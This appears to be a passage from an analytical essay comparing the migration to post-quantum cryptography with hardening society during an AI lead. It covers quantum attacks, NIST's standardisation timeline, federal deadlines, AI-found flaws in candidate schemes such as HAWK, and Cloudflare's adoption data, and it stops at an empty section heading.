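# What the migration to post-quantum cryptography suggests about hardening society during an AI lead

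## The two problems being compared

Post-quantum cryptography (PQC) is public-key cryptography that runs on ordinary computers and is designed to resist attack by both quantum and conventional computers. Governments and companies are installing it in place of RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which secure most internet traffic today, because a large and reliable enough quantum computer could break both. Nobody has built such a machine, which is called a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC). The unknown date when the first one works is called Q-day. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the standards that much of the world adopts. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions about Post-Quantum Cryptography*, some expect Q-day by 2030, many in 15 to 20 years, and others in 30 years or more.

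The migration to post-quantum cryptography is an attempt to replace a defence across a whole society before the attack on it becomes possible. Some AI developers now face a similar problem. A company trains a model that finds and exploits software flaws better than almost any person can, expects others to have an equivalent before long, and gives it first to organisations that can repair the flaws. Whether the migration is a useful guide to the AI problem depends on how each works.

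### One web connection

Suppose a customer opens a bank's website. The browser and the bank's server share no secret in advance, and all their traffic crosses networks that strangers operate. They need to agree on a key that no eavesdropper can learn, and the browser needs evidence that the machine it has reached belongs to the bank.

Agreeing on the key is called key establishment, and the usual method is a Diffie–Hellman exchange. In an example with small numbers, both sides start from two public numbers, 23 and 5. The browser picks a secret number, 7, raises 5 to that power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 17. The server picks 3, does the same and sends 10. The browser then raises 10 to the power 7, the server raises 17 to the power 3, and after dividing by 23 both have the remainder 14, which is their shared secret. A listener who has seen 23, 5, 17 and 10 must still find which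 power of 5 leaves the remainder 17. Trial and error is enough when the numbers are this small, but no published method lets an ordinary computer solve this "discrete logarithm" problem in any useful time when they are hundreds of digits long. Browsers mostly use an elliptic-curve version, which replaces the remainders with points on a curve and gives the same protection with much shorter keys. RSA, the other common public-key method, relies instead on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product.

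The exchange produces a key but does not prove who the browser shares it with. The server proves its identity with a digital signature, which shows who issued a message or program. The bank holds a private signing key, and a certificate from an outside authority confirms that the matching public key is the bank's. The server signs the opening messages of the connection, and the browser checks the signature against the certificate. An impostor can copy the certificate but cannot produce the signature without the private key. Phones and laptops check software updates in the same way before installing them.

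Public-key arithmetic is slow, so the two machines use it only at the start. Each machine then derives the same short key from the shared secret and switches to a symmetric cipher, which uses one key to both scramble and unscramble the data. The standard choice is AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard), with keys of 128 or 256 bits. AES encrypts the customer's password, balance and statements as they travel between the machines.

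### What Shor's algorithm breaks

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm that factors large numbers and computes discrete logarithms efficiently. It works by finding the period of a repeating pattern. For example, when successive powers of 7 are divided by 15, the remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so the period is four. Raising 7 to half that period gives 49. The numbers on either side of it, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5 with 15, respectively. Some starting numbers fail, in which case the algorithm tries another. For an RSA number of more than 600 digits, the pattern takes so long to repeat that a conventional computer has no practical way to find the period. A quantum computer can hold a vast number of exponents in superposition and compute their remainders together. It then applies an interference step, the quantum Fourier transform, after which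 a measurement is likely to give a value that reveals the period. The work grows roughly with the cube of the number's length, so doubling the length of an RSA key makes the attack take only about eight times longer, which is too little for longer keys to be a practical defense.

A variant of the algorithm computes discrete logarithms, including those on elliptic curves. A CRQC would therefore defeat both the key establishment and the signatures in the bank connection. Sarah D. (2024), in *On the Practical cost of Grover for AES Key Recovery*, a conference talk from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, cited an estimate of eight hours to break a 2048-bit RSA key on a machine with 20 million physical qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. Researchers have since considerably reduced the estimated resources the attack needs, but present machines are still far too small and error-prone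 to run it.

AES has no comparable pattern for Shor's algorithm to find. The best known quantum attack on it is a general search method, Grover's algorithm, which finds one key among N in roughly √N steps. For a 128-bit key, that means about 2⁶⁴ steps instead of 2¹²⁸. In *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda explains why this does not halve the key's strength, although many people have concluded that it does. The steps of Grover's algorithm have to run one after another, and splitting the search among many machines wastes most of the gain. With 65,536 quantum computers, each one's work falls only by a factor of 256. Valsorda assumes machines that run without error for ten years at one operation per microsecond, and even then the attacker would need about 140 trillion quantum circuits working in parallel.

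Valsorda estimates that breaking AES-128 this way takes about 4 × 10²³ times as much computation as breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve with Shor's algorithm. The units do not quite match, since he multiplies circuit length by width in one case and counts operations in the other, but even a correction of several thousandfold would not change the conclusion. NIST agrees, and its final transition roadmap of October 2026 does not require replacing approved symmetric methods with at least 128 bits of security, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. The NSA's rules for US national security systems do require 256-bit keys, which Valsorda attributes to a preference for one oversized standard throughout.

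So the migration concerns only public-key cryptography. That makes the job smaller, but the bank's customer is still exposed if the key establishment fails, because that step produces the AES key.

### Traffic recorded before the upgrade

Anyone who copies the bank connection's traffic as it crosses the network gets the opening messages and a stream of AES-encrypted data, which they can't read today. With a CRQC, they could run Shor's algorithm on one of the public values in the opening messages to find the secret number behind it. They could then compute the shared secret as the browser did, derive the AES key and read everything without having to break AES.

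Harvest now, decrypt later (HNDL) is the practice of recording encrypted data today in order to read it once its encryption can be broken. Some health records, intellectual property and national security information must stay secret for years or decades. Andrew Regenscheid, a NIST mathematician interviewed in NIST's *Quantum Computers May Put Internet Traffic at Risk*, says that waiting until a quantum computer can break the encryption is too late for such data, because an adversary may already have collected it.

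A later upgrade cannot protect traffic that an attacker has already recorded. When the bank adopts ML-KEM, the PQC method for key establishment that NIST standardised in 2024, the opening messages change only for new connections. Last year's recording still contains the old opening messages, and the bank can neither re-encrypt nor delete the attacker's copy. Modern browsers and servers pick fresh secret numbers for each connection and then discard them, which protects old traffic if a thief later steals the server's long-term key. Shor's algorithm can still recompute those secret numbers from the public values in the recording, without the long-term key.

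The remaining chance of avoiding harm is that the information's secrecy lifetime, the period for which it must stay confidential, ends before Q-day. For a one-time login code, that period is minutes. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* gives an example at the other extreme, in which a bank sends new customers' passport images and facial biometrics to an outside firm that verifies identities. The facial data stays sensitive for much longer because customers cannot replace their faces.

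Signatures do not have this problem. A forger needs a working quantum computer on the day of the forgery, and a browser that has stopped accepting the old kind of signature will reject the result. Changing the signatures in every browser and server a week before Q-day would therefore be soon enough, but changing key establishment that late would leave years of recorded traffic readable. This is why the US deadlines for sensitive federal systems put key establishment a year ahead of signatures. The NSA asserts that adversaries are already storing traffic, but how much anyone actually stores is a separate question of evidence.

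Encryption could also be broken without a quantum computer. On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other US federal offices announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. The offices judged that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". In a joint statement the same week, OpenAI and Anthropic said the discoveries came from tests of unreleased models. They wrote that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's PQC standards. NIST responded by promising to retire the old methods faster, but gave no new dates.

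Separately, Anthropic had published a quantum algorithm against some of the structured lattice problems, the family on which ML-KEM rests. According to Biometric Update, a panel of 21 cryptographers found that at the key sizes in use, it would take more computing resources than known attacks. They added that improvements to the algorithm could change their assessment. The replacement looks sound for now, but old recordings might become readable on a date other than Q-day.

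### What a lead in AI is for

OpenAI and Anthropic say they have restricted access to their cryptographic findings and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Applying the same reasoning to a whole model leads to an exclusive-access window, in which a developer gives a new AI model to selected defenders before others have an equivalent. The idea became prominent through Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), in which makers of widely used software and other chosen organisations use an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for flaws in their own systems.

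The purpose is to finish a sequence of steps before an attacker can start on the first. A defender uses the model to find a flaw, confirms that it is real, and reports it to whoever maintains the software. The maintainer writes and releases a correction, and the people who run the software install it, which is the only step that protects anybody. The hardening time is the time from a usable warning until a stated share of the exposed systems is protected. The hardening window is the time defenders have before an attacker can use the new capability against them, and an exclusive-access window is one kind. Anthropic acknowledged a likely mismatch between the two, saying that the work of defending the world's cyber infrastructure "might take years", while frontier AI was likely to advance substantially within months.

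In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argues that restrictions on a dangerous AI capability cannot last. She distinguishes the frontier, meaning the most advanced models at any given time, from a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. Few organisations can afford to train frontier models, but the cost of reaching a fixed level falls quickly once somebody has reached it. In her account, it is often only a couple of years before something that needed a world-class computing cluster runs on a gaming chip in a laptop. She asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until inspectors had to take an interest in anyone with a large enough plot of land. Controls on a fixed capability would likewise become more invasive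 and less effective each year.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) used cost figures to make a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. Training GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered to match its performance for a tenth of that. They distinguish adaptation, which reduces the harm from a capability that has already spread, from measures that change which capabilities exist or who can get them.

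Toner proposes using the time between a capability appearing in frontier models and in widely available ones to prepare for what bad actors will soon be able to do. She calls this time an adaptation buffer. It usually begins when a frontier model first demonstrates the capability, but it can begin earlier if tests clearly forecast it. She suggests lengthening the buffer by improving forecasts and by delaying the capability's spread for a limited time, for instance by keeping new models private for months or years. Much of the preparation she proposes requires no AI, such as training the operators of critical infrastructure, planning for recovery after a large cyberattack, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers these examples as a sketch and says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

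She also says the idea could fail if the buffer is too short or operators are too slow to change their practices. A new technique might suddenly make models that are already widespread much better at hacking, which would leave almost no buffer. She does not extend the argument to AI systems that escape human control.

An adaptation buffer and an exclusive-access window can end at different times. The buffer lasts until the capability is widely available, while exclusivity ends as soon as one outsider has an equivalent model. That outsider could be a rival developer, or a thief who has copied the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and has computers suitable for running it. The thief's chosen targets might then have no buffer left even while society at large has another year. Toner does not draw this distinction, which follows from comparing the two definitions.

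### What the comparison has to answer

The step from cryptography to AI is also an inference. Toner does not discuss the PQC migration, and the two cases differ in important ways. Cryptographers have known since 1994 which methods a quantum computer would break, and a standard replacement now exists. With a new AI model, defenders learn what needs repair only as they use the model, and the capability they are preparing for is already running on a company's servers. The analogy can supply hypotheses about where a hardening effort will stall and reference durations for checking a six-month plan, but it cannot prove anything about AI.

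The comparison addresses two questions. The first is how quickly defences can be put in place after a warning. The migration to post-quantum cryptography offers a long and well-documented record on this, from the first theoretical result to the systems that still lack protection. The second is how theft before those defences are in place changes the problem. A thief who takes encrypted data must wait for a quantum computer that can decrypt it, but someone who steals an AI model's weights can immediately use them against whatever the defenders have not yet repaired.

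## How long each stage from warning to standard has taken

Each stage of the migration to post-quantum cryptography ended with a dated public event, except the last, which has only a target date. The stages are as follows, in calendar years.

| Stage | Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery of the attack to an organised search for a replacement | Shor's algorithm, 1994 | NIST's call for proposals, 2016 | 22 years |
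| Call to selection | 2016 | NIST names its first four algorithms, 2022 | 6 years |
| Selection to published standards | 2022 | First three standards, August 2024 | 2 years |
| Standards to full deployment | August 2024 | US federal target, 2035 | 11 years (planned) |

Of the 41 years in total, 30 have passed and the other 11 are the US government's plan for its own systems. Officials count the middle stages differently. NIST calls them an "eight-year effort" on its page *Post-quantum cryptography*. Russell Vought, who directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that instructs federal agencies, refers to a 10-year process in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). His figure fits if he is counting up to the date of that memo, June 2026, when NIST was still evaluating further algorithms.

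### Which year counts as the warning

Hardening time should be counted from the first warning people could act on, and most people could not act on Shor's 1994 paper. At the time, nobody had built even a two-qubit quantum computer, and the mathematics for replacing the threatened cryptography was immature. Robert McEliece had proposed an encryption scheme in 1978 that still resists every known quantum attack, but at secure sizes its public keys take up hundreds of kilobytes. Oded Regev did not introduce "learning with errors", the problem from which ML-KEM descends, until 2005.

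The lesson depends on the starting year. If we count from 1994, more than half of the 41 years passed before NIST asked for a replacement, which suggests that institutions waste early warnings, although some of that time went into research that the later contest needed. If we count from 2016, deployment takes 11 of the 19 years, so the lesson is that installing a defence takes longer than choosing one. The US government set its 2035 completion date only in May 2022, when President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 10, leaving 13 years to finish.

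The best year to start counting from probably depends on who has to act. Cryptographers could begin work in 1994. Standards bodies had a strong reason to begin by August 2015, when the NSA announced that it planned to move to quantum-resistant methods. A bank or a government department had no finished standard to install until August 2024, so for the owner of a particular system the starting point is closer to 2024. For society as a whole, 2016 is a reasonable starting point.

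Owners could find out where they used vulnerable cryptography without waiting for a standard. In November 2022, before NIST had finished its standards, OMB's *Migrating to Post Quantum Cryptography* told agencies to start these inventories. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later checked 24 of them. According to MeriTalk's *GAO: Federal Agencies Haven't Fully Prepared for PQC Transition*, only one had done everything the auditors looked for in an inventory. Another had no inventory, and the other 22 had not fully accounted for their priority systems. GAO first issued these findings in a restricted report in September 2025, so the agencies had had nearly three years. A missing standard cannot explain this delay. Eighteen of the agencies reported that they lacked expertise in cryptography.

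The 22 years before NIST's call are probably the least useful part of the record for comparison with AI. An organisation with early access to a model such as Claude Mythos Preview is expected to start repairs at once, so it resembles a system owner in 2024 more than a cryptographer in 1994. This is an inference from the two timelines, and NIST and OMB do not make it in setting the deadlines.

### What eight years of public review bought

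NIST chose the new algorithms through an open contest in which cryptographers tried to break one another's designs. It had used the same approach for AES and for SHA-3, a standard for computing short fingerprints of files. Bruce Schneier, who entered two of these contests, compares them to demolition derbies in *NIST's Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2022).

In 2017 NIST received 82 submissions and accepted 69 as complete. It kept 26 for the second round in 2019 and named seven finalists and eight alternates in 2020. By Schneier's count, attacks eliminated 25 candidates in the first round and did similar damage to eight more in the second. So outside experts had found serious flaws in 33 of the 69 designs, nearly half, before NIST named its finalists.

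Two of the most important failures came later still. Rainbow was one of three finalists for digital signatures. Its security relied on the difficulty of solving many quadratic equations at once. In early 2022, when NIST was close to its decision, the cryptographer Ward Beullens showed that an ordinary laptop could recover a Rainbow signing key in just over two days. That July, NIST selected four algorithms and kept four candidates for further study, including SIKE, a method for key establishment. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE in about an hour on a conventional computer.

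SIKE's secret was a chain of maps between elliptic curves. For the key exchange to work, each side also had to publish where its secret map sent certain points. Castryck and Decru used that information and a theorem from 1997 to recover the secret. The underlying design had been studied publicly since 2011 without being broken, although the mathematics needed to break it was in print for all 11 years.

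Neither attack needed a quantum computer, so a bank that had replaced RSA with Rainbow or SIKE would have been less secure than if it had done nothing. If NIST had stopped in 2020 and standardised all its finalists, it would have standardised Rainbow. The extra years also let reviewers separate fatal weaknesses from tolerable ones. Schneier reports that researchers in the Israeli military had weakened Kyber and Dilithium, but NIST judged both still strong enough and standardised them as ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

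The review left most internet traffic on the old key establishment while it lasted, and anyone who recorded that traffic can keep it. A hybrid connection can avoid some of this exposure. The two machines run a conventional exchange and a post-quantum one, then derive the encryption key from both secrets, so an attacker has to break both. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of web traffic, tested SIKE in hybrid form on real connections. When researchers broke SIKE three years later, those connections were still as safe as ordinary ones.

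Hybrids suggest that defenders do not always have to wait for a review to finish if they add the new protection on top of the old. But hybrids take more resources to run and are harder to build correctly. Vought calls them an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap" and leaves the choice to each agency, and NIST considers them temporary.

### HAWK and the speed of review

NIST's current post-quantum standards produce large signatures, so in 2022 NIST asked for more candidates. In Cloudflare's 2026 survey of post-quantum signature schemes, an ML-DSA signature at the lowest security level takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. A design called HAWK needed 555 bytes. By May 2026, NIST had advanced HAWK and eight other candidates to a third round.

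On 28 July 2026, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on HAWK. HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Its security depends on how hard it is to find the transformation that turns one description of a lattice into another. Earlier researchers had proved that an attack would be possible if someone could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice. They had not settled whether HAWK's lattice had such a symmetry that could be found efficiently, and Mythos found one.

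The attack reduced the work of recovering a key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, from an expected 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. It still takes exponential time, and the larger versions remain impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its former strength. According to Cloudflare, a HAWK public key and signature together take 1,579 bytes, compared with 3,732 for ML-DSA. Doubling both would bring HAWK to about 3,158 bytes and remove most of its size advantage.

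The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing. The researcher guiding the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. Human experts had reviewed HAWK for two years, over two rounds, without finding the attack.

This is good evidence that AI can make one part of the review much faster: finding the flaw in a bad design. Comparing 60 hours with two years overstates the gain, because reviewers divided those two years among dozens of candidates and their other work. But HAWK and SIKE failed in similar ways. In each case, mathematicians had already published part of the attack, and somebody had to connect it to the scheme. A model that can read the whole literature and test many connections seems well suited to that.

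Checking a claimed attack can take longer than finding it. Mythos spent about a week improving an attack on a weakened version of AES, and two Anthropic researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. They could not confirm it by running it from start to finish, as Anthropic could with the HAWK attack from the same project, because no computer could carry it out in practice. Anthropic expects human checking to become the bottleneck as models produce more results of this kind.

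Formal proofs may reduce the work of reviewing results. Biometric Update reports that AI models wrote proofs for the lattice results Anthropic published in November 2026, and that a computer can check these proofs line by line. Such a proof can establish that a theorem is true, but not what the theorem means for the keys people use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, the outside panel that reviewed the work, had to judge that.

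A shorter review would also need a way to trust designs in which nobody has found a flaw, and an AI's failure to find one is weak evidence that a design is secure. Anthropic's first runs on AES produced nothing, which the model's output attributed to how thoroughly people had already studied the cipher. A researcher then told the model that models tend to give up on such problems because they assume they are impossible, and later runs found the improved attack. During the work on HAWK, one agent dismissed the decisive idea as infeasible before a second agent made it work. If Anthropic had stopped at either point, it would have missed a flaw that was there.

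One remedy is for AI companies to publish their failures as well as their successes. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* concludes from the experts it quotes that laboratories will need to share what they tried, which schemes withstood attack and how much effort each attempt took. With many such records from different models, reviewers might reasonably approve a design sooner. At present they cannot tell from a single dramatic success how often the same method misses a flaw.

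The review also has to continue after NIST has published a standard. The November attack does not threaten the key sizes in use, but Anthropic said the results had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, which ML-DSA also uses, and raised it for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient. The review group expects others to improve the attack soon. It asked NIST to prioritize standards built on more varied mathematics, even if they are somewhat less efficient, and advised users to choose the highest security level their applications can support.

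The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that the group also advised against waiting, arguing that a delay would prolong reliance on older systems, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. This seems right insofar as the choice is between ML-KEM and RSA. Systems installed now should also be easy to change later, which Vought's memo requires of federal agencies.

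AI probably makes rejecting candidates faster but also makes the standard of proof stricter, which could cancel some of the time saved. There is no sign yet that AI has shortened a whole contest. NIST's search for extra signature schemes is four years old and still has nine candidates, and Cloudflare expects the winners to arrive far too late for the first migration.

### What the official deadlines require

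The deadlines come from several authorities with different powers. In the United States, the president can direct federal agencies, and OMB issues instructions for carrying out those directions. The NSA sets separate rules, CNSA 2.0, for national security systems such as military and intelligence networks. NIST decides when its standards stop permitting an algorithm. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) publishes recommendations, and the EU's member states agreed on a coordinated roadmap in June 2025.

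| Rule | Whom it covers | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Memorandum 10 (May 2022) | US federal agencies | Remove as much of the risk as feasible by 2035 |
| CNSA 2.0 (published 2022) | US national security systems | New purchases from January 2027, with completion by 2035 (the NSA's dates before the 2026 orders) |
| Executive Order 14412 (22 June 2026) | The most important federal systems, except national security systems | Key establishment by 31 December 2030; signatures by 31 December 2031 |
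| OMB M-26-15 (24 June 2026) | The same systems, other highly sensitive ones, and eventually all other agency systems | The same two dates for priority systems; the rest by 2035 |
| NIST IR 8547 (27 October 2026) | Federal users of NIST standards, and others who choose to follow them | Old public-key methods deprecated after 2030 and disallowed after 2035 |
| UK NCSC guidance | British organisations, as a recommendation | Plan by 2028, priority systems by 2031, everything by 2035 |
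| EU coordinated roadmap | Member states, as an agreed plan | Start by the end of 2026, high-risk uses by the end of 2030, medium-risk uses by the end of 2035 |

NIST calls a method "deprecated" when users may continue with it but must accept some risk, and "disallowed" when they may no longer use it to protect anything. The faster phase-out that NIST promised in December may bring these dates forward.

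The strictest US dates cover a fairly narrow group. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), Executive Order 14412, applies them to "high value assets" and to "high impact systems", which are systems where a failure of confidentiality, integrity or availability could do severe damage. For power companies, banks and other private operators of critical infrastructure, the order offers only help with planning. It also directs regulators to propose a rule by mid-December 2026 that would require government contractors to meet NIST's standards by the end of 2030, though the rule won't be binding until regulators make it final.

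Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* likewise notes that the federal requirements do not apply to all businesses. Some governments can put pressure on suppliers in other ways. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI will stop certifying products without quantum-safe encryption in 2027. That could affect a manufacturer years before any government bans its customers from using the old methods.

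Vought divides the federal work into five phases. Agencies spend 2026 and 2027 on inventories and planning, then run pilots and move a few systems in 2027 and 2028. They move key establishment on the remaining priority systems between 2028 and 2030, signatures on those systems in 2031, and everything else by 2035. So agencies spend only the last two or three of the four and a half years between the order and its first deadline mainly on migration.

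Agencies must also meet an intermediate deadline of 2 January 2030 for supporting version 1.3 of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* explains that engineers have specified the hybrid exchange only for that version, so servers on older versions cannot use it. The NSA expects many servers to need only a configuration change, which makes this one of the quicker steps.

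Former officials disagree about whether the timetable is adequate. In FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*, Ann Dunkin, a former Department of Energy chief information officer, calls the 2031 date "way too late" because Q-day could come first and adversaries are probably already collecting data. Phil Stupak, who worked on cyber policy in the Biden White House, doubts that agencies could go faster. He says they often have to replace a high value asset as a whole, and manufacturers do not yet sell enough suitable equipment. Both could be right, since 2031 may be too late even if agencies cannot move faster.

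NIST published a draft of its migration roadmap, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (IR 8547; Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), on 12 November 2024 and took comments for two months. The final version appeared almost two years after the draft.

### How long earlier replacements took

NIST says that past cryptographic transitions took 10 to 20 years. According to MeriTalk, this period runs from standardisation to full integration into information systems, which includes building the algorithm into products, buying them and fitting them into existing networks. If this transition takes as long, the standards of August 2024 will be fully integrated between 2034 and 2044. Meeting the 2035 target would therefore require moving about as fast as the fastest earlier transitions. The first deadline for priority systems comes little more than six years after the standards. NIST concedes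 that the new deadlines "leave little margin", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026).

The replacement of SHA-1 is a useful test of the range. SHA-1 is a hash function, which reduces a file of any length to a 160-bit fingerprint. A signer signs the fingerprint instead of the whole file, so an attacker who can make two files with the same fingerprint can move a signature from one to the other. NIST published the replacement family, SHA-2, in 2002. In February 2005, Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced a method for finding two such files in about 2⁶⁹ steps, rather than the 2⁸⁰ that the design should have required.

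The next year NIST told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures by the end of 2010, and it later extended the deadline to the end of 2013. The main browsers stopped accepting website certificates signed with SHA-1 in the first half of 2017. In February of that year, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published the first pair of different files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. NIST announced in 2022 that the last federal uses of SHA-1 should end by 31 December 2030.

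Browsers stopped accepting SHA-1 about 15 years after SHA-2 was published, which is in the middle of NIST's range. The planned end of federal use of SHA-1 is 28 years after that publication. Counted from the 2005 warning, the figures are 12 and 25 years. None of that time went on a contest to choose a replacement, because SHA-2 had already been a standard for three years when the warning came.

DES, the cipher that AES replaced, has a similar record. NIST published AES in 2001, but many organisations kept using Triple DES, a stronger variant that applies DES three times. NIST allowed Triple DES for encrypting new data through 2023, 22 years after it published AES. So the range of 10 to 20 years seems to describe most of a transition fairly well but understate the time needed for the last systems.

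These cases cannot show how fast a replacement could go under pressure. Few people believed that the remaining uses of SHA-1 and Triple DES were about to cause a disaster, so the organizations still using them had little reason to hurry. The web moved sooner than the federal government as a whole partly because a few browser makers could force website owners to switch by refusing the old certificates. In large parts of the post-quantum migration, no small group can force the change this way.

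The technical work is also harder this time. SHA-2 fingerprints are somewhat longer than SHA-1 fingerprints, and software can usually handle them the same way. But an ML-DSA signature is about 38 times as long as the elliptic-curve signature it replaces, which can be too long for older protocols and devices. NIST predicted in a white paper that the change would be "more problematic" than introducing new conventional algorithms had been, as quoted in Inside Quantum Technology's *NIST Issues White Paper; Previews Post-Quantum Cryptography Challenges*.

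## What gets protected first and what lags

How soon a system gets post-quantum protection depends largely on how many people have to act first. Most web users got some protection without doing anything, because a few companies changed the default settings in browsers and networks. By December 2026, 73% of connections from people's browsers to Cloudflare used post-quantum key establishment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*. The servers still proved their identity with classical certificates.

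An organisation that migrates has to find its vulnerable cryptography, rank the systems that use it, switch their key establishment, replace their signatures and certificates, and finally stop accepting the old methods. These jobs overlap in practice, and each depends on different people.

### Finding and ranking the old cryptography

The system's owner has to make the inventory, because outsiders can see only a little of the cryptography. Anyone can connect to a bank's public website and learn which methods it offers. But the bank probably also uses RSA or elliptic curves in staff logins, backups, payment terminals and links between offices, and much of that is inside products it bought, so it has to ask the suppliers.

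Inventories fail when they miss systems or go out of date, and the GAO audit of 24 federal agencies found both problems. Besides the gaps in priority systems described earlier, most of the inventories left out some systems whose information agencies expect to be sensitive in 2035, according to Biometric Update's *GAO finds US agencies unprepared for quantum threats to digital identity*. MeriTalk reports that 23 agencies had no documented process for keeping the inventory current and 19 used no automated tools. Officials at 15 agencies considered such tools premature or wanted the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to recommend some first. One department has too many devices to inspect by hand. Its unclassified systems alone support more than four million, according to FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says*.

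The auditors' evidence runs from February 2024 to September 2025, so it predates the executive order of June 2026. The order required each agency to name a migration lead by July, and agencies had until 22 October to submit plans. The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and much federal purchasing, also started a working group on identity systems. Its first meeting, in August, had 40 participants from 17 agencies (GSA 2026). These steps are preparation, and they don't show whether the gaps in the inventories have closed.

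The federal deadlines put the most important and sensitive systems first, but ranking by sensitivity alone can produce the wrong order of work, because some systems depend on others. An internal certificate authority, which issues the digital credentials that an organisation's machines show one another, may store no secrets an outsider would want to read. But the other machines cannot get post-quantum credentials until it can issue them. Cloudflare plans to finish migrating its internal authority, among other components, by the end of 2026, a year before the rest, according to IT-Administrator's *Cloudflare und Chrome drücken beim Quantenschutz aufs Gas*.

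### Switching key establishment

Most of the web's progress has come from hybrid key exchange, which combines a classical method with a post-quantum one, an approach Google and Cloudflare tested with SIKE. In the usual web version, the browser's opening message contains a 32-byte elliptic-curve value and a 1,184-byte ML-KEM public key. The server completes the elliptic-curve exchange as before. It also creates a second secret, encrypts it with the ML-KEM key, and sends it back, and only the browser can decrypt it. Both machines then derive the AES key from the two secrets, so an eavesdropper would need both to read the traffic.

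Other protocols combine classical and post-quantum key exchange differently. According to Cloudflare, IPsec, which companies use to link the networks of separate offices, runs the classical exchange first. The key from that exchange encrypts a second exchange, which uses ML-KEM, and the machines mix the results of both into the session keys.

Both ends of a connection have to support the hybrid, and every device between them has to let it through. The browser's contribution grows from 32 bytes to 1,216, which pushes the opening message past the size of a single network packet. Some old firewalls, load balancers and servers can't handle a message split in two. *Automatic Key Exchange*, a Cloudflare engineering post by Ahmad, Jamal and Krivit, reports that about 0.34% of the servers in an earlier scan failed to connect when Cloudflare sent the post-quantum value first. That low rate would still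 mean 3,400 broken servers in every million.

These failures matter most on the connection between Cloudflare and a site's own machine, called the origin server. When someone visits a site that uses Cloudflare, their browser connects to Cloudflare, which for many pages then connects to the origin. Cloudflare can serve a logo from its stored copy, but it has to get a bank customer's balance from the origin. If that second connection uses classical encryption, someone who records it may still be able to read the balance later, even if the first connection is post-quantum.

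For years Cloudflare sent origin servers a classical key share first and let capable ones ask to start again with a hybrid post-quantum one. That broke nothing but added a round trip to almost every post-quantum connection. Cloudflare now tests each origin daily and tries sending the hybrid first on a small share of real traffic, then reverses the change if retries increase. It now sends the hybrid first for about 33% of the first batch of well over a million domains, and their owners did not have to configure anything. Post-quantum connections to that group rose from roughly 25 billion to 45 billion a day. Cloudflare could do this only where the origin's software already supported the hybrid.

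The gap between the two halves is large, although it has narrowed. The figures below come from Cloudflare's *Bringing more transparency to post-quantum usage, encrypted messaging, and routing security* (2026) and *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025), and from Tom's Hardware.

| Date | Visitors' traffic to Cloudflare with post-quantum encryption | Origin servers that support it |
|---|---|---|
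| Start of 2024 | Under 3% | – |
| Start of 2025 | – | Under 1% |
| October 2025 | Just over half | – |
| February 2026 | Over 60% | About 10% |
| December 2026 | 73% | 18% |

The two columns measure different things. The traffic figure covers what people's browsers send, so it leaves out most traffic between machines and gives busy sites more weight. The server figure weights every origin equally, but it covers only servers that run TLS 1.3, which the hybrid requires, so the share among all servers must be lower. A server that supports the hybrid may still be set to prefer another key exchange.

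Nearly all the public data comes from Cloudflare, which also sells migration services. Westerbaan (2026), in *The road ahead to a fully post-quantum Internet*, put Cloudflare's share at nearly 20% of all websites. That is a large sample, but Cloudflare upgrades half the connection for its customers, so sites without a network operator to do this are probably further behind.

Even origin servers have adopted post-quantum key establishment quickly since the start of 2025, and software defaults seem to be the main reason. New versions of widely used encryption libraries, including OpenSSL and the one built into the Go programming language, began turning on a hybrid of classical and post-quantum key establishment by default, so an administrator could get it from a routine update without planning to.

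### Whether to require hybrids

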